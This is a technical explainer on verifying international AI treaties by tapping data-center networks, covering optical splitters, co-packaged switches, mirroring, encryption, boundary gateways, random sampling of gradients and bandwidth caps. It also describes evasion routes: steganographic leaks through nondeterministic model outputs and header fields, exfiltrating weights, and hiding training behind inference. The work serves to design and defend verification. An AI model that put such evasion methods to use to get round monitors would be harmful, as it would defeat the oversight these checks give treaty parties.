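Whether optical links expose more traffic depends on which copper they replace. The following is inferred from announced designs, since nobody has tried to tap one. In an NVL576, traffic between racks moves over optical scale-up links. Without that system, the same traffic would cross scale-out fiber, which is easier to tap. The verifier therefore gains only if the faster links lead operators to split work across racks that they would otherwise have kept within one. Some activations would then cross fiber for the first time.

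A verifier who taps only the scale-out network would be worse off, because all the traffic between GPUs in a large training run could stay inside one scale-up group. By the same arithmetic as for a single rack, a group of 576 Rubin GPUs could repeat the training of Llama 3.1 405B in about two months, and a group of 1,152 could do it in about one.

If the verifier also taps the fiber between the racks of a group, the largest unit whose internal traffic stays hidden is again a single rack. But the verifier then has far more traffic to sample. Chen (2026), in *Nvidia CPO roadmap positions TSMC COUPE for next AI infrastructure wave*, reports that NVIDIA expects bandwidth per rack to grow from about 130 terabytes per second with Blackwell to more than 1,000 with Feynman.

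Optical links inside the rack, as in the Ayar Labs design, would help verification because traffic that copper now hides would cross fiber. The group of accelerators whose internal traffic stays hidden could shrink from 72 or 144 to a single tray or less. The verifier would still need space for the splitters, enough light for the copied signal, and access to the data format and any encryption keys. Patel and colleagues expect NVIDIA to keep copper inside its racks even in the Feynman generation, so an agreement reached this decade would probably have to treat each NVIDIA rack as a unit whose internal traffic passive taps cannot intercept.

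## What can be captured inside switch and network chips, and who controls it?

A verifier who wants to capture traffic that never crosses a fiber has to get it from a chip that handles it as bits. Every cluster already contains chips that could copy this traffic, but the prover runs them. A chip supplied by the verifier would sit in the path of the prover's live traffic.

### Mirroring and counters in ordinary switches

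Port mirroring is the cheapest option because most data center switches already have it. The switch chip copies the data after correcting transmission errors, so the copy is clean with either pluggable or co-packaged optics. Mirroring uses ports but adds practically no delay. Eight mirror ports on a 64-port switch can carry at most a seventh of the traffic that arrives on the other 56 at full load. Sampling needs much less capacity. nacicankaya proposes reading 0.01% of the traffic that a group of 256 GPUs exchanges with other groups, or about 20 Gb/s, which a single mirror port could easily carry.

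But mirroring is least available for the traffic a verifier most needs it for, which runs over copper inside a rack. That traffic passes through NVLink switches, and nacicankaya expects that copying it there would take a modified chip. NVIDIA's mirroring manual covers its Ethernet switches, whose links a splitter can mostly reach anyway.

Switches also keep telemetry, a running record of their own operation. They count the bytes and errors on each port, and the optics report temperatures and light levels. Telemetry adds no delay and doesn't include the traffic itself, but a byte counter could show that a link was busy when the prover had declared it idle. The optical engines in co-packaged switches add little to this record because they handle only analog signals, so the byte and error counts have to come from the switch chip.

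All these numbers come from the prover's equipment. A verifier with splitters could test them by counting the bytes on a randomly chosen fiber for an hour and comparing the total with the switch's counter for that link. If the counters kept passing, they would be decent evidence about the fiber links the verifier had not measured, but much weaker evidence about the copper inside a rack, where the verifier has no independent count.

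### Capture in the network card

Recent servers often contain a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processors and operating system. In NVIDIA's Vera Rubin racks, a system called BlueField Astra connects the DPU directly to the cards that carry traffic between GPUs. The DPU can configure and monitor those cards, but the server's own operating system cannot. NVIDIA says this is the first time the DPU controls all of a server's network traffic.

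According to NVIDIA, the DPU's software includes DOCA Flow, which inspects and filters packets in hardware, and DOCA Argus, which reads selected parts of the server's memory. Argus lists the running programs, compares their fingerprints with the expected ones, and checks which files and network connections they use. It installs nothing on the server and keeps working if an attacker takes the server over.

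This is close to what a treaty verifier would want, except that NVIDIA built it to protect cloud providers from their tenants. The provider administers the DPU and decides what it records. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, assumes a worst case in which the prover is a government acting together with all its domestic companies. (Cankaya also wrote the research note on taps published under the name nacicankaya.) In that case, the provider and the tenant are on the same side. The prover would probably not accept giving the verifier the administrator's account, because the verifier could then block or redirect the prover's traffic.

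On InfiniBand clusters, the DPU also cannot capture the contents of training traffic. According to WWT, a technology reseller, that traffic goes through separate ConnectX-9 cards, and the DPU's software can report only metadata about it.

### Modified switch chips and retimers

To copy the copper traffic inside a rack, a verifier would need hardware that nobody sells yet. nacicankaya describes two versions.

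The first is a switch chip with an extra output, which the note calls a "tapswitch". Inside an NVLink switch, traffic moves between ports as ordinary digital data, so a small added circuit could copy a sample of it to a monitoring port. nacicankaya compares the chip area this would take to that of the factory-test circuits chip makers already include, and expects no delay on the live path. NVIDIA lists 216 terabytes per second of NVLink bandwidth for a Vera Rubin rack, so a 0.01% sample at full load would be about 170 Gb/s, which one fast port could carry.

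Only the chip's designer can add such a circuit, which for NVLink means NVIDIA. A modified switch would also select the sample inside a chip that the prover runs, so the verifier would have to trust the chip to sample as specified. With splitters on every fiber, the verifier's own equipment selects which fiber to read, and the prover cannot see the choice.

The other version is a retimer with a monitoring output, inserted into a copper link. A retimer must recover the bits before resending them, so it briefly holds a full copy of the traffic. It could also handle Rubin's two-way copper links, because it terminates the link on each side and can subtract the signal it is sending from what it receives.

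Each retimer adds about 60 nanoseconds today, and nacicankaya expects more at 224 Gb/s, where the retimer has to process whole sequences of symbols to identify each one. Light travels about 12 meters through fiber in that time, while copper links in a rack are at most about two meters long. A message between two GPUs in a rack crosses two links, one into the switch and one out, so a retimer on each would add 120 nanoseconds each way.

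In principle, a verifier needs only a retimer maker to cooperate. Credo, which makes chips for fast links, planned to start production of a 224 Gb/s retimer in the third quarter of 2026. But someone would have to fit retimers to as many as 5,000 cables in a Vera Rubin rack and provide power and cooling for each, which is hard to imagine without NVIDIA's help. nacicankaya expects either version to be costly and to take at least a year to reach manufacturing.

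A retimer could also go between a pluggable module and its socket, though nacicankaya considers this speculative. Co-packaged switches have no such socket, but the servers at the other end of their links usually do.

| Capture point | What it copies | Added delay | Who has to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Port mirroring | Packets that cross the switch, except any that the mirror port drops | Practically none | The prover's administrator |
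| Telemetry | No traffic, only volumes, errors, temperatures and light levels | None | The prover's administrator |
| Network card or DPU | Packets in and out of one server, or only metadata about them | Capture can slow the traffic | The prover's administrator, and NVIDIA for the software |
| Modified switch chip | A sample of the traffic inside a rack | None expected | The chip's designer |
| Retimer in a copper link | Everything on that link | About 60 ns per retimer, probably more at 224 Gb/s | The retimer's maker, and probably the rack's |

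### Why glass is easier to trust than silicon

The simplest splitter is two glass strands fused together so that some light leaks from one core into the other. Another kind is a pattern etched into a small glass chip. Cankaya notes in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* that neither kind contains transistors, firmware or anything an operator can update. Both sides can examine a splitter under a microscope. Either side could also take one to a laboratory at short notice, if the installers make the splitters easy to swap.

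A switch chip has billions of transistors, and what it does with a packet also depends on its firmware and settings. Inspectors who opened one would learn nothing about its settings and very little about its firmware. Cankaya's working paper therefore treats any information-processing chip as untrusted by a side that did not make it, even after inspection.

The closest precedent is nuclear arms control, where inspectors need to trust that an instrument's reading of a warhead is real, and the host needs to trust that the instrument leaks no secrets. Cankaya reports that researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics both sides could trust, and have failed at anything more complex than extremely minimal custom chips. He also quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system".

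In one experiment that Cankaya cites, researchers changed how a chip behaved by altering only its doping, the traces of other elements that give silicon its electrical properties. The altered chip had the same circuit layout as the original, and the change was nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope.

The arms-control work shows how hard it is to prove that a chip is clean, and the fabrication research shows that a hidden change is possible. Neither shows that anyone has tampered with a commercial switch. A verifier may not need proof that a chip is clean, though. Cankaya argues that a prover must hide its cheating every time, while the verifier needs to catch it only once. If so, a chip that might be compromised is still useful as one of several checks, but it would be a poor choice as the only one.

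A verifier using a splitter still needs a receiver with a signal processor to turn the light into bits, and that processor is as hard to inspect as any other. But the splitter delivers the same light to each side, so the verifier can read it with a chip from its own supply chain. With a mirrored copy, the verifier receives finished data from the prover's switch and has nothing to compare it with.

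If the retimer came from the verifier, the verifier could trust the copy, but the prover's traffic would run through a device that could alter it.

### Attestation, open designs and cross-checks

Remote attestation, one proposed way to make chips easier to trust, lets others check what software a chip is running. The manufacturer puts a secret signing key into each chip. When the chip starts, it computes a fingerprint of the software it loads and signs it with the key. Someone elsewhere can then check the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compare the fingerprint with that of an approved version. A switch with this feature could show that it had started with approved firmware.

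That check assumes that the manufacturer gave keys only to genuine chips, that each chip matches its design, and that nobody has extracted a key. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes the signature as covering the software loaded at launch, so the verifier would still have to know that the approved software stops an administrator from turning mirroring off later.

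The record of such features is mixed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites Intel's count of 55 flaws found in 2024 in Intel and AMD hardware for confidential computing and related security functions. It also reports one hardware expert's claim that researchers have broken the guarantees of every dedicated security chip they got hold of. The paper allows that some track records have improved and that existing features may be good enough. But a flaw in the hardware itself usually lasts as long as the chip, and the paper estimates that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

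A manufacturer's nationality also matters. An American verifier could probably accept NVIDIA's certificate for a chip in China more easily than a Chinese verifier could accept one for a chip in Texas. Cankaya doubts that rival states would trust commercial vendors to resist foreign governments, let alone the vendors' own.

Open designs replace the manufacturer's word with inspection. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes that both sides agree on one simple published design for monitoring devices, oversee manufacturing, scan the finished devices and take a random sample apart. Sampling works well against any change that a laboratory can see. If someone had altered 1% of the devices and inspectors dismantled 300 at random, the chance of finding at least one altered device would be:

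1 - 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

This assumes that the laboratory would recognize the alteration, but it might miss changes to doping. Automatically matching a scanned chip to its published design is also still a research problem. The approach suits a small device that only copies and hashes traffic, but hardly suits a 100 Tb/s switch chip, because that design is one of the vendor's main assets and is far too complex to review in the same way.

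Field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs) offer some protection without anyone publishing anything, because they leave the factory blank and the buyer loads the circuit afterward. A chip is harder to sabotage at the factory if the staff there do not know what it will do. nacicankaya cites a German network card for classified traffic, approved up to the SECRET level for Germany, the EU and NATO, whose maker configures the FPGA in a secure facility. This reassures the side that configures the chip, but not the other side.

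In a cross-check, each side trusts only its own device. Splitters deliver the same input to both devices, and no result leaves the site until the two outputs agree. To cheat, a prover would have to compromise the verifier's device as well as its own. Some of the treaty designs that tap fiber are based on this idea.

The method assumes that each side can make at least one chip that it trusts. Cankaya notes that securing the supply chain for a signal processor takes years and expensive infrastructure, even for a single country's security agencies. The method also assumes that guards and inspections prevent changes to the installed cabling, and that the two sides have agreed what to do when the outputs differ, since a faulty part can cause a mismatch as easily as cheating can.

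Cross-checks do not rescue port mirroring. If the prover's switch supplied an incomplete copy to both devices, they would agree about the incomplete copy.

### What a tap gets from an encrypted link

Someone who copies all the traffic on an encrypted link still needs the key to read the encrypted data. Links are usually encrypted with AES-GCM. The sending chip uses a secret key and a counter to generate a stream of random-looking bits, then flips each bit of the data wherever the stream has a 1. The receiver generates the same stream and flips the bits back. A short tag on each message lets the receiver detect any change made in transit. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) explains that a chip can compute the stream before the data arrives and work on many blocks at once, which suits very fast links.

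Encrypted data (ciphertext) is as long as the original, so a tap still shows how much traffic crossed the link and when. What else can be captured depends on which chip encrypts the data and who holds the keys. The table below is inferred from where each arrangement decrypts the data.

| Who encrypts | Copy from the fiber | Copy from the switch chip | Can the prover supply the keys later? |
|---|---|---|---|
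| Nobody | Readable | Readable | Not needed |
| Each device, one link at a time | Ciphertext | Readable | Yes, if the devices save them |
| Servers or network cards, end to end | Ciphertext with readable addresses | Ciphertext with readable addresses | Yes, if the server holds and saves them |
| GPUs in confidential mode | Ciphertext | Ciphertext | No |

When every device encrypts its own links, the switch has to decrypt each packet to forward it. A treaty verifier would then have to choose between an unreadable copy from a splitter on the fiber and a readable copy mirrored by the prover's own switch chip.

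Keys that the server holds solve this. nacicankaya notes that the operator can store them and share them after the session ends, when they no longer protect live traffic. The hash scheme also still works, because AES-GCM always produces the same ciphertext from the same key, counter and data. A prover who kept all three can regenerate the bits on the fiber and match the tap's hash.

### NVIDIA's encrypted links in 2026

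NVIDIA has moved quickly from leaving its GPU links unencrypted to encrypting them. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes an earlier mode for servers with several GPUs, called Protected PCIe, which encrypted traffic between the main processor and the GPUs but left NVLink unencrypted to preserve performance. In June 2025, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* estimated that encrypting all 900 gigabytes per second of an H100's NVLink traffic, at about 75 operations per byte, would take about 3% of the chip's computing power.

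Blackwell GPUs can now encrypt NVLink. In June 2026, Asad and Grunseid measured the effect on performance by running the same work on an eight-GPU server with the protection on and off. Encryption reduced NVLink bandwidth by 10 to 18%, and small writes took about four times as long to arrive. Serving a model with 229 billion parameters was about 1.5% slower on four GPUs and 3% slower on eight. Training on eight GPUs was 10 to 13% slower, entirely because of encrypted communication between GPUs. Asad and Grunseid both work for a confidential-computing company, which would benefit from low figures, so the training figure is probably not exaggerated.

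With encryption, a cloud company that serves models for outside customers can offer them strong privacy while losing a few percent of its speed. A laboratory that trains its own models on its own machines would lose much more speed and has no tenants to reassure, so training clusters may stay unencrypted for longer. That would help a verifier, because gradients are among the main things it would look for when tapping the network between GPUs.

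The Vera Rubin racks extend the protection to the whole rack, encrypting every bus across 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the NVLink network, according to VentureBeat. NVIDIA (2026) announced in May that shipments would begin in the fall, and its product page describes the rack as in full production. In the same announcement, NVIDIA named eleven cloud companies adopting its confidential computing, including Microsoft Azure, CoreWeave and Lambda, but did not say how many of their GPUs run with it switched on. In April, nacicankaya judged that most frontier AI computing still ran on unencrypted internal networks.

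Encryption may also reach the fiber between racks. NVIDIA's DPU software can encrypt network traffic at up to 800 Gb/s. If WWT is right that InfiniBand training traffic bypasses the DPU, this encryption would not cover training traffic in clusters built on InfiniBand switches such as the Q3450. It is more likely to cover Ethernet clusters, though nacicankaya expects that low-overhead encryption of direct memory transfers between servers will need Rubin-generation hardware at the earliest.

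### Keys that the operator never holds

In confidential mode, the keys belong to a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the chip that outside software, including the operator's, cannot read. The GPU releases its session keys only after attestation confirms the hardware and software. nacicankaya writes that if the keys are temporary and never leave the protected hardware, neither the prover nor the manufacturer can recover them once the session ends.

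A prover who rents GPUs to customers would have neither the keys nor the unencrypted data. A prover who runs its own model could save a copy of the data, because its software handles it unencrypted inside the protected environment. But without the key, nobody could show that the saved copy matches what crossed the link.

Copying inside the switch chip probably fails here as well. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* describes the link between GPUs as untrusted, with the receiving GPU decrypting the data into its own protected memory, so a modified NVLink switch would have only ciphertext to copy. Consistent with this, Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode blocks a feature that lets the NVLink switch send one GPU's data to several others at once. Confidential mode also disables NVIDIA's tool for tracing what a GPU runs, so the operator loses one of its sources of records.

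The simplest remedy is to leave confidential mode off on links that the verifier taps. On the Blackwell server that Asad and Grunseid tested, the mode is a setting on each GPU. But with the mode off, customers would lose their hardware protection against a dishonest operator. nacicankaya replies that taps on the data center's outside connections would catch an operator who sent customer data out. This protection is narrower because the operator could still read the data inside the building.

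The alternatives all depend on NVIDIA or a comparable vendor. The checks could run inside the protected environment, with attestation to confirm the result, but the verifier would again be relying on the vendor's silicon. A device in the middle of the link could hold an encrypted session with each GPU and read the traffic between them. Cankaya considers this possible but more complex, and the GPUs would presumably have to accept the device's credentials. Cankaya also mentions key escrow, in which a custodian keeps a copy of the keys. The vendor would have to build an export function for keys generated inside a GPU, and customers who bought confidential mode to stop anyone else reading their data would have reason to object.

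## Which treaty verification designs depend on tapping fiber inside the cluster?

Only some verification designs require copying traffic between accelerators, which weak optical signals, copper links and encryption all make harder. Several proposals call for monitoring only the links between the data center and the outside world, where the switches' optics hardly matter. Others rely on sampling what accelerators send each other, and co-packaged switches make those designs more expensive and technically riskier.

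### How a copy becomes evidence

Most of these proposals separate recording from checking, as in nacicankaya's scheme of hashes and later challenges. Cankaya's system overview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) follows one chatbot request through such a process.

A request enters a monitored group of servers over the frontend network, and the answer leaves the same way. The verifier's tap splits the traffic into pieces without interpreting them and hashes each piece. The prover stores the traffic and a manifest listing which hashes belong to which answers or files.

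When the verifier challenges a hash, the prover must load the matching data into an isolated auditing cluster inside the data center. The cluster has at least three groups of computers from different supply chains: one that the prover trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one that a third party trusts. Each group checks the data against the hashes, runs the declared model on the recorded request, and compares its answer with the recorded one. A verdict leaves the cluster only when the groups agree.

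A prover who cannot produce data that match a hash fails the challenge. If a rerun gives a different answer, the discrepancy needs to be investigated.

Hashes have to be long enough that two different pieces of traffic almost never share one. A 400 Gb/s link can carry 595 million of the smallest Ethernet packets per second, according to Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing*, a set of lab notes. If the tap hashed each packet to 64 bits, the first accidental match would come after about 5 billion packets, or nine seconds. With 128 bits, the first match would take more than a thousand years.

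The verifier could also misuse the hashes by guessing a prompt, hashing the guess and looking for a match. nacicankaya suggests choosing the boundaries between pieces so that this guessing is infeasible. One way, not spelled out in the note, would be to let each hash cover packets from many users.

### Designs that watch only the boundary

Cankaya's overview places taps on the frontend network by default. Text on that network shows what someone asked a model to do, while the gradients and activations sent between accelerators are hard to interpret without a record of the computation that produced them. Frontend traffic is also low in volume and tolerates some delay.

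The design puts a perimeter around a group of machines and allows only monitored links to cross it. For serving models, the perimeter can be as small as a pod of a few hundred accelerators, and all activations stay inside. For training, it has to enclose every machine in the run, possibly the whole cluster, unless the verifier also samples traffic between pods. Inspectors don't need to tap a co-packaged switch inside the perimeter and only have to confirm that none of its cables leads out.

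*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) proposes "digital perimeters" and deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes these perimeters as committing to a cluster's traffic, which means fixing a record that the prover cannot later change. Co-packaged and linear-drive optics would affect such a perimeter only if the perimeter cut across the cluster's fast links.

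Cankaya and colleagues build on this idea with a gateway for every link between a data center and the outside world. It sits just behind the point where the data center decrypts incoming internet traffic, so it usually handles readable data. The gateway hashes the contents of each group of packets. But a prover could hide messages in details the hash does not cover, such as a connection's port number or packet timing. The gateway therefore overwrites the free fields in packet headers with random numbers, holds packets briefly, and releases them on a fixed schedule.

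Whoever chose those random numbers could also use them to send messages. The prover's device and the verifier's device therefore each commit to a number before seeing the other's. They then reveal both numbers, and the gateway combines them bit by bit, so neither side can control the result.

The gateway doesn't depend on the cluster's switches. It receives and resends traffic with its own transceivers, and the splitters that let each side monitor the other are on the gateway's links. Its designers can choose lasers and receivers that leave plenty of light to spare for the splitters.

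Boundary taps are also cheap. nacicankaya estimates that chatbot traffic from 200,000 GPUs comes to about 600 Gb/s at the edge of the data center, and allows for 100 times as much, or 60 Tb/s, to be safe. Handling that would take about 150 FPGAs at $5,000 each and 300 transceivers at $450 each. The total of $885,000 is just under 0.01% of the $9.3 billion cost of such a data center. The cost estimate leaves out guards and inspections, and nacicankaya lists the real mix of traffic at the edge as an open question.

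### What a boundary tap misses

A boundary tap records what goes in and what comes out, so it provides no direct evidence of the work in between. Cankaya and colleagues accept that their gateway would not stop a secret workload, but argue that the workload is useless unless its results can leave, which they can do only through the gateway. Instructions can get in easily, since a prompt can contain anything, so the argument depends on how much information can leak out.

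The largest leak is through the model's answers. A model can give slightly different answers to the same prompt because rounding errors in a GPU depend on the order of its operations. A verifier who reruns a request therefore has to accept small deviations, and a prover could hide a message in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that these deviations could carry about 0.1 bits per token (a word or part of a word). At 2,000 tokens per second per GPU, 200,000 GPUs could leak 40 million bits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

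A leak this small would be of little use for running a secret chatbot service. By nacicankaya's estimate, a compactly encoded token takes 16 to 32 bits, so hiding 0.1 bits in each declared token would allow secret answers totaling only 0.3 to 0.6% of the declared output.

Secret training is harder to stop this way because months of computation produce a single file. GPUs that train in secret cannot also produce declared answers, which shrinks the leak. But if nine-tenths of the GPUs trained and one-tenth served users, the leak would still be 4 million bits per second, enough to get the model out in 23 days. The verifier would have to notice that most of the GPUs were producing no declared answers.

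If reruns reproduced answers exactly, the prover could no longer hide data in deviations between the original answers and the reruns. Cankaya and colleagues cite research showing that the same hardware, software and batch size already give identical answers in many systems. They also cite software DeepSeek released in 2026 that gives identical answers whatever the batch size. nacicankaya guesses that strict rules on outgoing traffic could cut the total leak to around 100 bits per second, presumably assuming exact reruns. At that rate, a one-terabyte model would take about 2,500 years to send. Catching secret training with boundary taps therefore depends more on reproducible inference than on tapping hardware.

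But some results are much smaller than a model. The result of a secret experiment comparing two training methods could fit in one bit. A secretly trained model could also do research inside the building, so that only its conclusions would leave. Cankaya and colleagues recognize that hidden computation combined with tiny messages is the remaining risk, and they look to other checks, including taps on the internal networks, to address it. Boundary taps alone would therefore work better for an agreement about which models companies may offer to the public than for one meant to slow AI research.

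Taps must also intercept all or almost all communication to be effective, according to MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026). In laboratory tests, researchers have sent about 1,000 bits per second over three meters using radio signals from a computer's memory. nacicankaya considers such channels negligible if the verifier adds radio jamming and similar defenses.

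### Taps on the storage network

A tap on the storage network can catch a prover who loads an undeclared model, but not one who uses a declared model for undeclared work, because that model's weights are already in memory.

The verifier can hash all of this traffic at low cost because it comes in bursts. nacicankaya cites figures from DeepSeek's file system, which averages about 3 gigabytes per second and peaks at about 40. Several groups of servers can share one set of hashing processors as long as the prover does not saturate all the storage links at once. For a unit of 256 H100 GPUs, the note's design includes capacity for 12% of the installed storage bandwidth, or about 3 Tb/s. The FPGAs for this cost $15,000 to $30,000 and the optical receivers another $20,000 to $30,000, for a total of 0.3 to 0.5% of the unit's $12 million price.

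If every link on the storage path uses multimode fiber, the verifier also has to replace some transceivers, which adds about $40,000. According to an appendix to the note, storage taps come to 0.6 to 0.75% without these replacements. But the figures add up to that range only with the replacements included, so 0.3 to 0.5% looks right for a network that already has single-mode fiber.

Switch optics matter here because the cheapest version relies on passive splitters. The storage ports in the example run at 200 Gb/s, and the verifier needs only one suitable stretch of single-mode fiber along each path. Tapping newer hardware is harder. NVIDIA's BlueField-4 network cards carry storage traffic at up to 800 Gb/s, and some clusters run storage and frontend traffic through shared switches. If those switches are co-packaged, the storage taps have the same optical problems as taps between accelerators.

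### Random sampling between accelerators

The traffic between accelerators is the best evidence of training, but there is far too much to record. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and four coauthors, lists taps on this traffic as one of six independent layers of verification. The other five rely on security features in the chips, sensors that measure quantities such as power, whistleblowers, staff interviews, and intelligence agencies.

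These taps record random samples that include kernels, the small programs that GPUs run. The verifier reruns some kernels in a secure facility and checks whether the samples fit the declared code. Baker and colleagues call this last step an unsolved problem. They consider individual chips very difficult to tap, so the practical places for taps are the network cards, cables and switches that connect servers. There, the verifier would see gradients but would probably miss most kernels, because a GPU normally receives them from the processor in its own server.

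The verifier could modify network cards or switches instead of using passive splitters, so co-packaged optics would not rule out this layer. If the taps failed anyway, the other five layers would remain.

nacicankaya's sampling scheme is more detailed. A unit of 256 H100 GPUs connects to the rest of the cluster over 256 links of 400 Gb/s, which carry up to 204.8 Tb/s counting both directions. Every link has a passive splitter, and an optical switch picks one of the 256 copies at random for a receiver and an FPGA to read, so no link is a safe place to hide traffic.

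A device that continuously recorded one direction of one link would capture about 0.2% of the traffic. The proposed sample is 0.01% (about 20 Gb/s), so the device would need to record only a twentieth of the time. Such a small sample may be enough because one captured block of gradients is effectively unique. If one transfer in a thousand came from undeclared training, 3,000 random samples would have a 95% chance of including at least one of those transfers.

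The prover labels each transfer with its job, training step and model layer. The verification cluster uses the label to rerun that part of the declared job and compares the result with the sample. An undeclared job would need a false label, and the rerun would not match the sample.

Because the prover would struggle to store or exactly reproduce all the gradients for a later challenge, the tap may have to keep the sampled data itself. At 20 Gb/s, that is about 216 terabytes a day for each unit. The prover's unencrypted gradients would then sit in a device the verifier built, so the prover would presumably insist on keeping that device in the building and controlling everything that leaves it.

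### What co-packaged ports change in the sampling scheme

The scheme treats each link as one fiber. This is true of modules that combine all their lanes in one fiber per direction, but nacicankaya lists links that spread data over several fibers as an open problem. The Q3450 has four fibers per port in each direction, so a unit of 256 links would have 1,024 outgoing fibers and need four optical switches that always select the same link. At the note's price of $10,000 to $15,000 each, the switches would cost $40,000 to $60,000, compared with $25,000 for the entire original device.

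The verifier could instead read one fiber at a time. Each lane of a Q3450 port almost certainly carries whole packets, so the verifier would get readable pieces of a gradient block and could compare them with the same pieces from a rerun. This would require fewer receivers, but the labels would have to identify every packet. The method would not work on switches that divide packets among the lanes.

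The larger uncertainty is whether the copy carries enough light for a receiver to read it directly. The scheme's low price assumes that it does, but at the Q3450's 200 Gb/s per lane the receiver would probably need an amplifier.

When a link is hard to tap, the note's main fallback is to replace its transceivers with ones that are easier to tap. This is impossible on a cable between two co-packaged switches.

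The change helps the verifier in one respect. nacicankaya estimates that converting an existing cluster from multimode to single-mode fiber would take about 1% of the data center's total cost, compared with 0.1% if the operator specifies single-mode fiber when buying the equipment. NVIDIA's co-packaged switches already use single-mode fiber, so their operators would avoid the conversion, which is probably the largest part of the scheme's upper cost estimate.

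### Ranking the designs by their dependence on switch optics

| Network tapped | What the verifier records | Estimated share of data center cost | Dependence on switch optics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data center boundary | Hashes of all traffic | Under 0.01% | Very low |
| Storage | Hashes of all traffic | 0.3 to 0.5% | Partial |
| Scale-out network between accelerators | A random sample of about 0.01% | 0.2 to 1.5%, depending on the level tapped | High |

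The cost estimates are nacicankaya's, and the last column is an inference from how each tap works. At the boundary, the verifier can put its own powered device in the path because a few milliseconds of delay do no harm. The storage network carries much more traffic, but the verifier can choose which stretch of fiber to tap and hash the bursty traffic at its average rate. Between accelerators, delay slows training directly, so the note's design uses passive splitters on every link, which have to work with whatever light the switch sends.

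nacicankaya would also install taps in this order, because boundary taps offer the most security for the money. Larger copper groups strengthen that case by keeping more traffic off the fiber altogether. But the most fragile tap is also the one that measures large-scale training directly. A treaty that limits training would lose more from the new optics than one that covers only the use of finished models. In the online discussion of his working paper, Cankaya recommends starting with inference and auditing finished models until training verification is ready.

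The limited supply of optical switches is another reason to start at the boundary. For a worldwide treaty covering the 100 million H100 equivalents expected by 2027, the note's figures imply about 390,600 switches, one for every 256 GPUs. The note's estimate of the current stock, 15 million H100 equivalents, would need about 58,600. Manufacturers made about 10,000 optical switches in 2023, and one forecast puts output at more than 50,000 a year by 2029. If co-packaged links needed four each, the shortage would be much worse. nacicankaya expects boundary taps first, storage taps within months to a year, and taps between accelerators over several years.

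### Limiting bandwidth instead of copying traffic

A verifier could also cap the speed of the links between groups of accelerators, so that the groups can serve users but cannot train a large model together. Kulp and colleagues at RAND proposed in 2024 that the chips themselves restrict fast communication to a fixed set of accelerators. Scher and Thiergart (2024) explored how external network equipment could enforce such limits, according to Cankaya and colleagues. In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) examine how a company could use a cap on internal bandwidth to show that it is serving customers and not training new models. They present their analysis as a starting point.

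By a rough calculation, a cap on outgoing bandwidth could separate training from chatbot use. The gradients of Llama 3.1 405B take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. A unit of 256 H100s could send one copy in about 0.06 seconds using its full 102.4 Tb/s of outgoing bandwidth, but would need about 11 minutes under a cap of 10 Gb/s. Training needs such an exchange at every step, while the unit's chatbot answers need only about 0.8 Gb/s. Methods that compress gradients or exchange them less often would narrow the gap.

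The main objection concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks. Generating those attempts is inference, which a cap permits. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes a developer that uses 95% of its computing power, all of it under verification, to generate attempts, and the other 5%, in secret data centers, to compute the updates. Training might then continue at a similar efficiency. The developer would have to keep sending updated models to the monitored servers, but a one-terabyte model would arrive in about 13 minutes under a 10 Gb/s cap, so the cap alone would be a weak obstacle. A tap on the same link would be a stronger one, since the incoming weights and outgoing attempts would not match the declared model.

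A cap on bandwidth between units does not require copying the light, so the optical margins of co-packaged ports do not matter. Enforcement would change slightly, because inspectors could fit slower modules to a conventional switch, but co-packaged ports have no modules to replace. Inspectors could instead remove cables or route the remaining ones through an external device that limits the speed. The cap would not limit training inside one large scale-up group.

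### How far the prototypes have got

Amodo Design has published tests of the hashing step, which it aims to run on a 400 Gb/s link. Its first prototype is an ordinary server with a 32-core processor and a fast network card. With packets of 1,500 bytes or more, the server hashed traffic as fast as it arrived, using either the AES-GMAC or the SipHash algorithm. With the smallest packets, 64 bytes long, none of the tested algorithms kept up. This may matter little between accelerators, where operators use packets of up to 9,000 bytes.

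AES-GMAC and SipHash need a secret key, which is a problem for a treaty. If only the verifier holds the key, the prover cannot recompute the hashes to check that the tap is honest. If the prover also has the key, it can construct false data that match a recorded AES-GMAC hash. BLAKE3, the one tested algorithm that needs no key, reached full speed only with 9,000-byte packets. nacicankaya proposes running SHA-3, which also needs no key, on FPGAs.

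Amodo also tried NVIDIA's BlueField-3 network card, which would take up less space than a server. Its built-in encryption hardware reached only about 162 Gb/s because every packet had to cross the card's memory twice, and its general-purpose cores were also too slow. Amodo concludes that putting a server on every link is probably unacceptable when a verifier must monitor more than 10,000 links, and that some verification plans will need FPGAs or custom chips. Amodo has not yet built its FPGA version.

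These results fit the ranking above. A data center with 600 Gb/s of chatbot traffic could hash it with two such servers, or 150 if the traffic were 100 times as heavy. A cluster of 131,072 GPUs has at least that many network cables, and hashing all their traffic would take one server per cable.

The tests provide little evidence about co-packaged optics. In the first tests, Amodo ran a copper cable from one port of the network card to the other, and none of the published tests included an optical splitter. Cankaya reports that Amodo is investigating whether passive splitting works at 53 to 112 billion symbols per second under realistic conditions. He writes that the answer will determine whether taps inside the cluster can be deployed quickly and at a realistic cost.

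The wider program is behind schedule. *Fides*, an open-source software testbed for a packet-hashing tap, summarizes a status report in which Amodo assessed 17 engineering tasks for a proposed slowdown agreement between the US and China. Four were active, six had not started and seven were not on track.

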